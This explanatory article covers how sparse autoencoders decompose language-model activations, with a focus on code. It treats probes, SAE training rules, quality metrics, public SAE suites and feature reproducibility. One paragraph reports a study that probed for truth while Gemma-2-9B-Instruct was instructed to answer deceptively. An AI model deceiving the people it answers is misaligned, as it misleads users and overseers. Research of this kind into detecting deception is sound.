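# Sparse autoencoders and the concepts language models use when they write code

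## How a language model writes code, and what using a concept means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. People can often name a component by looking at the text on which it is active. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions early examples such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output.

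Code suits this kind of study unusually well. Programmers can precisely define concepts such as a loop counter, or a variable that adds up a list, without referring to language models, and tests can show whether a generated program works. When a model writes working code, researchers can therefore ask whether anything inside it corresponds to "loop counter" and, as a separate question, whether the code it writes depends on that thing.

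### One function, token by token

Here is a short Python function.

```python
def scan(values):
    total = 0
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        total += v
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return total, best
```

For the list `[4, 9, 2]` it returns 15 and 9. The variable `total` keeps a running sum, and `best` keeps the largest value so far. Both patterns are familiar to programmers. In Jorma Sajaniemi's taxonomy of variable roles, from the psychology of programming, `total` is a *gatherer* and `best` is a *most-wanted holder*. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses his eleven roles to study what language models represent about variables. Each role is a concept in the sense used here, a property that a person can define independently of the model.

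Before a language model receives the function, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word or operator, so `total += v` might become ` total`, ` +=` and ` v`. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express as a running sum:

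*vector after layer n = vector after layer n−1 + attention output + MLP output*

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. Since every part of the model only adds to the stream, the activation after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the twenty layers have added. A researcher can therefore subtract part of that sum or add a vector of her own.

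After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Suppose the text so far ends with `if v >`. The candidates include ` best`, ` total` and ` 0`, and a competent model gives most of the probability to ` best`. Something in the activation at `>` must therefore favour the variable that keeps the maximum over the one that keeps the sum. It could be a record of what the two variables do, or only an association between `if v >` and names like `best` that often follow it.

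Attention in these models runs only from a token to the ones before it, so at the token ` total` in the line `total += v`, the model has not yet processed the `+=`. To test the effect of position, Vasson and colleagues measured how often a classifier reading the activation scored a program higher than an edited version in which the variable had lost its role (guessing gives 0.5). At one of the layers they examined, the figure was between 0.495 and 0.594 at the variable's own name, and between 0.790 and 0.915 at the end of the statement. A report that a model "does not encode" a role may therefore only mean that researchers read the activation at too early a token.

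### Neurons and directions

Researchers can look for a concept in a single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP. A neuron active only on running sums would be easy to match to that concept, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The same neuron might be active on legal text and on DNA sequences. Peng and colleagues give this as the reason researchers turned to SAEs. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of units as SAE features do, and they trace a model's computations with neurons alone.

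The case against interpreting single entries of an activation is stronger for the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to interpret neurons individually. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted the layers to match, the model would compute the same thing, so there is no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

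Researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations, usually of length 1. Researchers measure how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product). The field's first working assumption is that a concept corresponds to such a direction, so that the dot product measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which a model encodes something nonlinearly.

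A companion assumption, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This idea is still in dispute. On a flat sheet, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If three directions are spaced 120 degrees apart, any two have a dot product of −0.5, so a concept present at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 for each of the other two. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, and the false readings become small. They still add up, so this works only if few concepts are present on any one token. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because many overlapping directions would have to share the same few thousand axes.

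### Decodable, represented, used

A researcher can use an activation in two ways. The first is to read it, which means running the model on some text, recording the vector at a chosen layer and token, and computing something from it. Reading an activation doesn't change the rest of the model's run.

Changing a model's activations tests how they affect its output. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the direction represents a concept, the text that follows should show more of that concept. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, or everything along one direction, from an activation before the computation continues. If the output depended on what was removed, it should change.

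The standard tool for reading is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. For the running example, one would collect activations from thousands of variables, label each "accumulates a sum" or "does not", and fit a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · activation + b* is positive for accumulators and negative for the rest. To check that the probe has not just memorised its training data, researchers fit it again on random labels and compare the accuracy. The meaning of a good score is less settled. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes interpretations ranging from the weak claim that the information can be extracted to the stronger claim that this is how the model does its task.

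A concept is *decodable* if a classifier can recover it from an activation. It is *represented* by a feature, one unit of an SAE, if that feature is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. The model *uses* the concept if the model's output depends on it.

The word "feature" is confusing here because researchers define it differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it, so a structure that the model ignores does not count as a feature. Peng and colleagues use the word for any number that a network computes. The second definition is safer because it leaves open whether the model uses a feature until an experiment has tested it.

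The probe for accumulation could get nearly every test example right from variable names alone, because in ordinary Python, variables that accumulate a sum have names like `total` and `sum`. Two small edits to the function would show whether it does. The first renames `total` to `x1` throughout and leaves the accumulation in place. The second is a counterfactual edit that keeps the name but changes `total += v` to `total = v`, so that the variable holds only the latest value. If the probe tracks accumulation, its score should stay high after the renaming and drop sharply after the counterfactual edit, whereas if it tracks the name, the opposite will happen.

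SAE features can be misread in a similar way. A feature that is active on `total += v` may be responding to the operator `+=` rather than to the accumulation of values. The same operator occurs in `i += 1`, where the variable only counts steps.

The worry about names is practical because models rely on names themselves. Predicting a program's output should depend only on its structure, but Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found that hiding the names lowered success at this task from 85.4 to 71.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, had four models, all from 2024 or earlier, complete partly written functions. Misleading names taken from an unrelated program lowered the share of tasks whose first solution passed the tests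 by 17 to 34 percent, while neutral placeholders such as `var0` lowered it by at most 6 percent. When nearby lines were enough to determine the answer, as in a test on inferring a variable's type, renaming changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, in no consistent direction.

This also complicates the claim about use. Suppose the probe has found the name rather than the concept, and the model writes different code after a researcher ablates the probe's direction. The model did use something, but it may have been the word "total". Interventions therefore need the same control for names as probes do.

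Probes on code can find more than names. When Vasson and colleagues replaced the variables' names with neutral ones, their probes' ranking score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell by at most 0.017, to about 0.88, while a classifier with access only to the names dropped to chance. The probes could therefore decode something about behaviour, or at least about the surrounding code.

But even a probe that tracks accumulation and ignores the name may detect information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues describe such information as left over from earlier processing. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, distinguishes information that an outsider can decode from information that the rest of the network can use.

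Experiments have shown a gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses, though so far mostly outside code. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction down into SAE features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for 16 random features. The first two groups differed in degree, and the difference narrowed to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent when the features were chosen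 on one half of the data and tested on the other.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, ablating the features that fed only the probe never changed the model's top prediction for any of four concepts, although it shifted the probe's score for most of them. This is partly a result of how the features were selected, since the probe-only group consists of features that the tracing method had not connected to the output.

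If ablating a concept doesn't change a model's output, the model may still use that concept. It may hold the same information in a second place, or reach the same output by another route. The ablation may also have failed to remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that after the common practice of deleting a single probe direction, a new probe trained on the ablated activations can still find the concept. In the paper's experiments, erasing the whole subspace that linear probes could read showed that the models did depend on it. Researchers can check for this problem by training a new probe after the ablation and interpreting the result only if that probe can no longer find the concept.

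A convincing case for each claim about `total` therefore needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: a classifier can recover "accumulates a sum" from the activation | A probe beats a classifier that has only the names, keeps its score after renaming, and loses it when an edit removes the accumulation | Whether any later layer draws on the information |
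| Represented: a feature responds to accumulation | The feature is active on accumulators under many names and spellings, and inactive on look-alikes such as `i += 1` | Whether the code the model writes would differ without the feature |
| Used: the output depends on the concept | Steering or ablation changes the generated code in the way the concept predicts, more than a random direction does, and the program still passes its tests | Through which other features the effect reaches the output |

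## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that researchers have thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from unlabelled activations. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record the activation at a chosen layer for every token, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few directions. The SAE can therefore learn a feature that responds to running sums, for example, without anyone labelling examples of them.

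### Encoder and decoder

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*:

*f = σ(E x + b)*

The matrix *E* has one row for each feature. Multiplying *E* by the activation *x* gives the dot product of *x* with each row, and *b* adds a constant for each feature. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of the results to zero. In one SAE from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an activation of 2,048 numbers becomes about 32,000 feature strengths, and the rule keeps 50 of them.

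The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features:

*x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c*

Here *d₁* is the decoder direction of the first feature, *f₁* is its strength, and *c* is a vector that is the same for every token. The decoder directions form the dictionary. The sum *x̂* is the reconstruction, and *x − x̂* is the reconstruction error.

Each feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder row determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In *Gemma Scope*, a report on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) start the two as the same vector and let training move them apart. A researcher who names a feature after the text that activates it is relying on its encoder row. Steering with the feature normally adds its decoder direction, so the name may not fit the effect.

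Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Take the activation (3, 4), set all the constants to zero, and let the dictionary contain three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are two simple ways to rebuild the activation exactly:

*3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)*

*5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)*

Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either of them, so the choice depends on how the training rewards sparsity. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the constants to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

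*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)*

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared entries of *x − x̂*. The second is a penalty that rises as more features are active, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error.

Early SAEs for language models used the L1 norm, the sum of the feature strengths, as the penalty. It is 3 + 4 = 7 for the first decomposition and 5 for the second, so it favours the third direction. A count of the active features would also favour that direction, since it is 2 for the first decomposition and 1 for the second. Early SAEs used the L1 norm instead because SAEs learn by gradient descent, in small steps, and weakening a feature from 3 to 2.9 lowers the L1 norm slightly but doesn't change the count.

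*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a loophole in the L1 penalty. Halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the decoder directions halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction the same. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length 1.

### ReLU and shrunken activations

The simplest sparsity rule is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Combining it with an L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose only the third feature is active, at strength *s*. The squared error is then (5 − *s*)², the penalty adds λ*s*, and their sum is smallest at *s* = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best strength is 4.5 and the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6), even though the same feature at strength 5 would give an exact reconstruction.

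Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They took trained SAEs, kept the decoder and the choice of active features for each token fixed, and adjusted only the strengths to minimise the error. In ReLU SAEs the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been holding them down.

ReLU also lets through features that should be inactive. If the three directions in the example are also the encoder rows, their dot products with (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5. All three are positive, so all three features are active. The decoder then outputs (6, 8), twice the activation. The squared error is 25, the same as for a reconstruction of (0, 0).

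Training could lower the constants *b*. With −4 for each feature, the encoder returns (0, 0, 1), so only the third feature is active, but at a fifth of its proper strength. Training can also change the encoder rows. For example, the row (1, −0.75) gives 3 on the activation (3, 0) and 0 on (3, 4), so it no longer responds to activations along the third direction. But when there are more features than dimensions, no set of rows can cancel every overlap.

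### JumpReLU and TopK

Both problems arise because ReLU uses the same number to determine whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ:

*JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise*

With a threshold of 4.5, the pre-activations 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). The penalty is λ times the number of active features, so it no longer depends on how strong they are.

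Again, the count has no useful gradient, and neither does the threshold, since moving θ from 4.5 to 4.51 changes nothing for this activation. But the average loss over many activations does change, because a few of them lie just at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from those in a narrow window around θ. If the feature reduces the error there by more than it adds to the penalty, the threshold moves down, and otherwise it moves up. In tests on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same L0.

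TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues use, keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, the example again keeps only the third feature, at strength 5. The training loss needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing shrinks the strengths. When Gao and colleagues readjusted the strengths of TopK SAEs, they found no consistent upward shift. TopK also lets a researcher set the number of active features directly. To get 50, she sets *k* to 50, whereas with an L1 or JumpReLU penalty she has to try several values of λ and measure the L0 that each produces.

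### Fixed budgets and BatchTopK

TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of features. A closing bracket may need only a few, while the activation at `best` in `if v > best` could reflect the variable's role, its type, the comparison and the enclosing loop. Gao and colleagues list this fixed number as a limitation of their method.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit on active features to a whole training batch rather than to each token. With a batch size of 4,096 tokens and *k* = 32, they keep the 131,072 largest pre-activations in the batch. In their tests, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the low counts came from the marker that opens each text, where the activation contains little information.

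This rule is used only in training, because a feature's activity should not depend on which other texts are in the batch. For use after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest strength that survives in each of many batches and take the average as a single threshold for all features. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with one shared θ. At an average of 32 active features, it had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every setting but harmed the language model's predictions less only at *k* = 16.

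*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method to train all its SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gets similar control with JumpReLU by penalising the squared distance between the number of active features and a target.

### Split features and Matryoshka training

All of these rules reward using few active features, which can distort the dictionary. Suppose that in the example (1, 0) stands for "this variable holds a number" and (0, 1) for "the loop changes this variable", and that the language model handles the two separately. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then stands only for their combination. Training still favours it, because when both occur together in these proportions, it can reconstruct the activation with one active feature instead of two. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues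 (2025) call this feature composition, and give the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle".

They describe two further distortions that get worse in larger dictionaries. In feature splitting, several specific features replace a general one, as when features for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single "punctuation mark" feature. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. For instance, a feature for female names may stop responding to "Lily" once a separate feature for "Lily" exists, because that feature's direction already includes what the general one would add.

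Absorption would be easy to misinterpret in code. A feature for running sums might be active on accumulators called `acc` and `result` but inactive on `total`, because a separate feature for the word `total` is active instead. Someone testing the running-sum feature on `total += v` would conclude that it doesn't represent accumulation, but the SAE has split the concept across features according to the variable's name.

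Matryoshka training, which takes its name from the nested Russian dolls, changes the loss. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires several reconstructions, each from a longer initial part of the list:

*loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ features)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ features)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all features)‖²*

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues reconstructed activations from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. If "female name" is among the first 2,048 features and "Lily" comes later, the smallest reconstruction doesn't include the "Lily" feature, so "female name" must be active on "Lily" or the error there will be large. Early features thus tend to stay general, and later ones can specialise without leaving gaps in the early ones.

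They first tried this on artificial data with known features, in which a specific feature never occurred without its general one. In an ordinary SAE, the general feature was inactive whenever a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered both. They then tested features for the first letter of a word on Gemma-2-2B. With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and it needed only one feature per letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70 rather than 72 percent), and training took about 50 percent longer.

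First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always clear, but they only test spelling. They don't show whether the method keeps "running sum" as a single feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method substantially reduces splitting, absorption and composition on a standard set of tests, but doesn't ensure that a second training run will find the same features.

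### Training text, layer and width

The training text limits what an SAE can learn. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of the same kind of text that Google had used to train its first Gemma models. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and the project used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. They left out tokens that only mark the start or end of a text. The Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length, which occurred mostly at the first token of a text, because they destabilised training.

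The length of the passages also matters, especially for code. Gao and colleagues ran the language model on passages of only 64 tokens, and suggest that this may be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour. In a long function, `total = 0` may be hundreds of tokens before `total += v`. If the passage begins between these two lines, the activation cannot contain information about the variable's initial value, so no SAE can extract it.

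The choice of layer is a compromise. Gao and colleagues trained on a layer about five sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that late layers contain many features but the very last ones are specialised for predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues avoided the choice for their two smaller models by training separate SAEs at every layer on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. Researchers can then look for the layer where a concept first appears, but they have many more features to search, which makes chance matches more likely.

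An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary. Wider SAEs rebuild activations more accurately. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same accuracy, and that doubling the width required roughly one and a half times as many training tokens before the error stopped falling.

Leask and colleagues, cited in the Matryoshka paper, doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest were similar to features in the smaller one. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single active feature but would explain nothing. In the two-dimensional example, this dictionary would have one direction for each angle in the plane.

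Many features in a wide SAE may also be dead, meaning they are never active on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in Gao and colleagues' definition). Under TopK, a feature that never ranks among the *k* largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so it can't improve. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of features died in Gao and colleagues' experiments. To reduce this, the researchers initialized the encoder rows as copies of the decoder directions and added a loss term that trains dead features to rebuild the current reconstruction error. With both changes, only 7 percent of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead.

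The Qwen Team adopted the same extra term and found few dead features in almost all its SAEs. The term works less well when very few features are allowed to be active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found many apparently dead features in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 15. Those features did activate occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. A feature for an unusual piece of syntax could likewise count as dead on ordinary text but still be useful for code.

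Features that are active too often cause a different problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10 percent of tokens than an earlier design did, and that people found these frequently active features harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000. McDougall and colleagues removed them by adding a penalty on features that are active very often.

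### Measuring quality

Three figures appear in nearly every report. L0, the average number of active features per token, measures sparsity. Variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures:

*variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)*

Many reports give the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus the fraction explained. If the average activation in the example is (0, 0), guessing that average every time gives a squared error of 25. The shrunken reconstruction, (2.7, 3.6), has an error of 0.25, so it explains 99 percent of the variance. The overshooting one, (6, 8), has an error of 25, so it explains none.

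For the third figure, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the language model continue, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. This increase in loss better reflects how well the model can use the reconstruction, because an error counts only if it affects the later layers. The increase doesn't always match the unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues found that the unexplained variance was about the same at all three places in a layer, but the loss rose most for the residual stream. They suggest that this is because all later layers read from the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output contributes only a small part to it.

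The scale used to report this figure can make an SAE look much better than it is. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions from their largest SAE into GPT-4, the SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, on a scale where 0 means replacing the activation with zeros and 100 means leaving it intact. But putting zeros in the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore also compared the result with less heavily trained models, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

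None of the three measures shows that a dictionary has the right features. Both decompositions of (3, 4) score perfectly on the last two, and the combined feature gives a better L0 even if the model treats that feature's parts separately. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of the quality of an SAE or its features.

### What the reconstruction error leaves out

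At an L0 of 40, the SAEs in the Matryoshka comparison left 28 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of this may be noise. Gao and colleagues found that their curves of error against width fitted much better if they assumed that some error would remain at any width, and they suggest unstructured noise as one explanation. Some may be structure that a sum of directions cannot capture. Some comes from ordinary concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues list as open problems how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

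Even a small error can contain important information, because variance measures size, not relevance. If the activation in the example had a third entry, making it (3, 4, 0.2), and the dictionary had no direction along that entry, the SAE would lose the entry completely but still explain 99.8 percent of the squared length. If a later layer used that entry to choose between `best` and `total` as the next token, the SAE would have lost the information needed for that choice.

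Finding no feature for "running maximum" is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Researchers can check by training one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. If only the first probe detects the concept, the SAE has lost it.

One remedy is to change the training objective. McDougall and colleagues briefly fine-tuned some of their SAEs on a mixture of the squared error and the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction. This favours features that affect the prediction over those that merely account for a lot of variance.

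The mix of training text affects which concepts end up in the error. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature for a common phrase would lower the squared error by 1 on one token in 100, an average reduction of 0.01 per token. A feature for running maxima would lower it by 4, but on only one token in 10,000, an average reduction of 0.0004. Training will favour the phrase. If code makes up 2 percent of this text, running maxima would be fifty times as common in a code-only corpus. The average reduction would then be 0.02, and training would favour the running-maximum feature instead. With the original mix, the SAE has to describe `best = v` with broad features such as "assignment" or "Python", and whatever is specific to the running maximum ends up in the error.

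The size of the effect in practice depends on the width and the actual mix, and it can't be determined from the published averages. Both Gemma Scope reports evaluate their SAEs mainly on text like their training text, so an SAE could score well overall but fit code poorly. A researcher who wants to study code should measure variance explained and the rise in loss on the kind of programs she plans to use.

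If a sparse autoencoder is trained only on code, the constant *c* can represent whatever all the activations in the corpus have in common, so the dictionary may have no feature that separates code from prose. The dictionary may also fit other kinds of text less well.

### The open suites

Training an SAE for every layer is expensive, so most researchers start from dictionaries that others have released.

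| Suite | Language models | Layers | Features per SAE | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | 16K to 1M | Several levels for each SAE |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All, with more widths at four | 16K and 256K, up to 1M at the four | Targets of 10 and 100, or 10, 50 and 150 at the four |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | All | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
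| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B | All 64 | 40,960 | 50 |

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. The count rises to more than 2,000 SAEs if it includes versions with different sparsity. Most are for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The suite covers three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model.

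Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to Gemma Scope, on 19 December 2025. It has SAEs for the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model, and includes transcoders, a related tool for tracing computation. For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues trained the base SAEs further on conversations made up of user prompts from public collections and Gemma's answers. Google's page for one of these models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends SAEs with 64K or 256K features and an L0 of 30 to 60.

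The new SAEs also use Matryoshka training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the project's web page, says this helps them detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws. But the technical report lists as an open question whether these SAEs resolve feature splitting.

Llama Scope provides SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries, which have eight features per activation dimension, and Gemma Scope SAEs that have an L0 of about 100.

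*Qwen-Scope* offers TopK SAEs for the residual stream of seven models, trained on the Qwen Team's own pretraining data. All seven are base models except Qwen3.5-27B. The two whose names end in "A3B" are mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their weights for each token. Each has one set of SAEs with 32K features and *k* = 50, and another with 128K features and *k* = 100. Since width and *k* change together, comparing the two sets cannot separate the effect of width from the effect of *k*.

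These suites were all trained on general text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was trained on programs that Qwen3.8 wrote and on public collections of programming exercises. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens, less than 3 percent of what the most lightly trained Gemma Scope SAEs received. The reported FVU is 0.06 to 0.23, depending on the layer. These figures look better than the 0.28 to 0.30 in the Matryoshka comparison, but that comparison used a different language model and different text, and nobody has independently checked the Qwen figures.

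The release also gives some evidence that specialising SAEs in code makes them worse on other kinds of text. Its creator saved the SAEs after 50 million tokens and then trained them on 60 million more tokens of code. On the model's "thinking" text, the reasoning it writes before an answer, the performance lost by using reconstructed activations grew from 8.5 to 16 percent.

This suite was meant to select features for a draft model, a small network that proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Hiding 1,000 code features from the draft model lowered acceptance by 18.3 percent, while hiding random features made almost no difference. The selected features therefore contain information that helps the draft model predict what Qwen3.8 will write. The experiment does not show whether Qwen3.8 itself relies on these features when it writes code, because its activations were left unchanged.

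## Whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder

Two research groups could train SAEs on the same language model, and one could find a running-sum feature while the other finds nothing like it. In that case, the feature may depend more on the SAE's size, training loss or random starting weights than on how the model represents programs. Researchers have tested this by changing the SAE while keeping the model fixed, and by replacing the model with an untrained one.

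### Why an SAE might recover a model's concepts

The theoretical case dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks, known as toy models, to compress a list of concept strengths into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. One example had five concepts and two neurons. If the concepts often occurred together, the network stored two and dropped the rest. If each concept was rare, it stored all five as directions spaced evenly around a circle. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this example for general readers.

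Neighbouring directions on this circle have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of −0.81. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. When the network subtracts 0.31 from each and replaces negative numbers with zero, only the first concept remains. But if the first and third concepts are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same steps leave only the second concept, which was absent. This is why the network stored all five concepts only when each was rare.

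An SAE has to solve the reverse problem of finding the directions from the activations alone. Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning long before language models existed. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, summarise classical results showing that gradient-based training can recover the true directions, typically if few concepts are present at once, they occur independently, and their directions overlap little. They also cite recent work on what happens when these conditions fail, including cases where more than one dictionary fits the data.

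Concepts in code do not occur independently. A running sum nearly always comes with a loop, and a loop counter always does. If two concepts always occurred together and in the same proportion, every activation would contain the same mixture of them, and no method that uses only the activations could separate them.

The SAE's design also influences the directions. Costa and Tolooshams define the *effective interference* between two features as

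*overlap of their directions × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when both are active*

Two features with similar directions don't interfere if they are never active on the same token. In the simplest SAE, each encoder row equals the decoder direction and there are no constants. Overlapping features that are active together then distort each other's readings, so training pushes their directions towards right angles. An SAE with constants or separate encoder rows can correct for the distortion without removing the overlap. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small research model, Costa and Tolooshams found that each design led to its own consistent pattern of overlap. So the angle between two decoder directions is weak evidence about how the language model relates two concepts.

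### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two SAEs can contain the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features before comparing them, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and checked whether each feature got the same partner both times.

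The two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, shared only 30 percent of their features. The overlap tended to be greater for SAEs trained on smaller models, and for smaller SAEs trained on the same model.

A feature with no match in another SAE isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the whole three-dimensional space, but the highest dot product between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67. Researchers commonly require 0.7 for a match, so they would find no shared features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is named for the possibility that individual features change between runs while the space they span stays the same.

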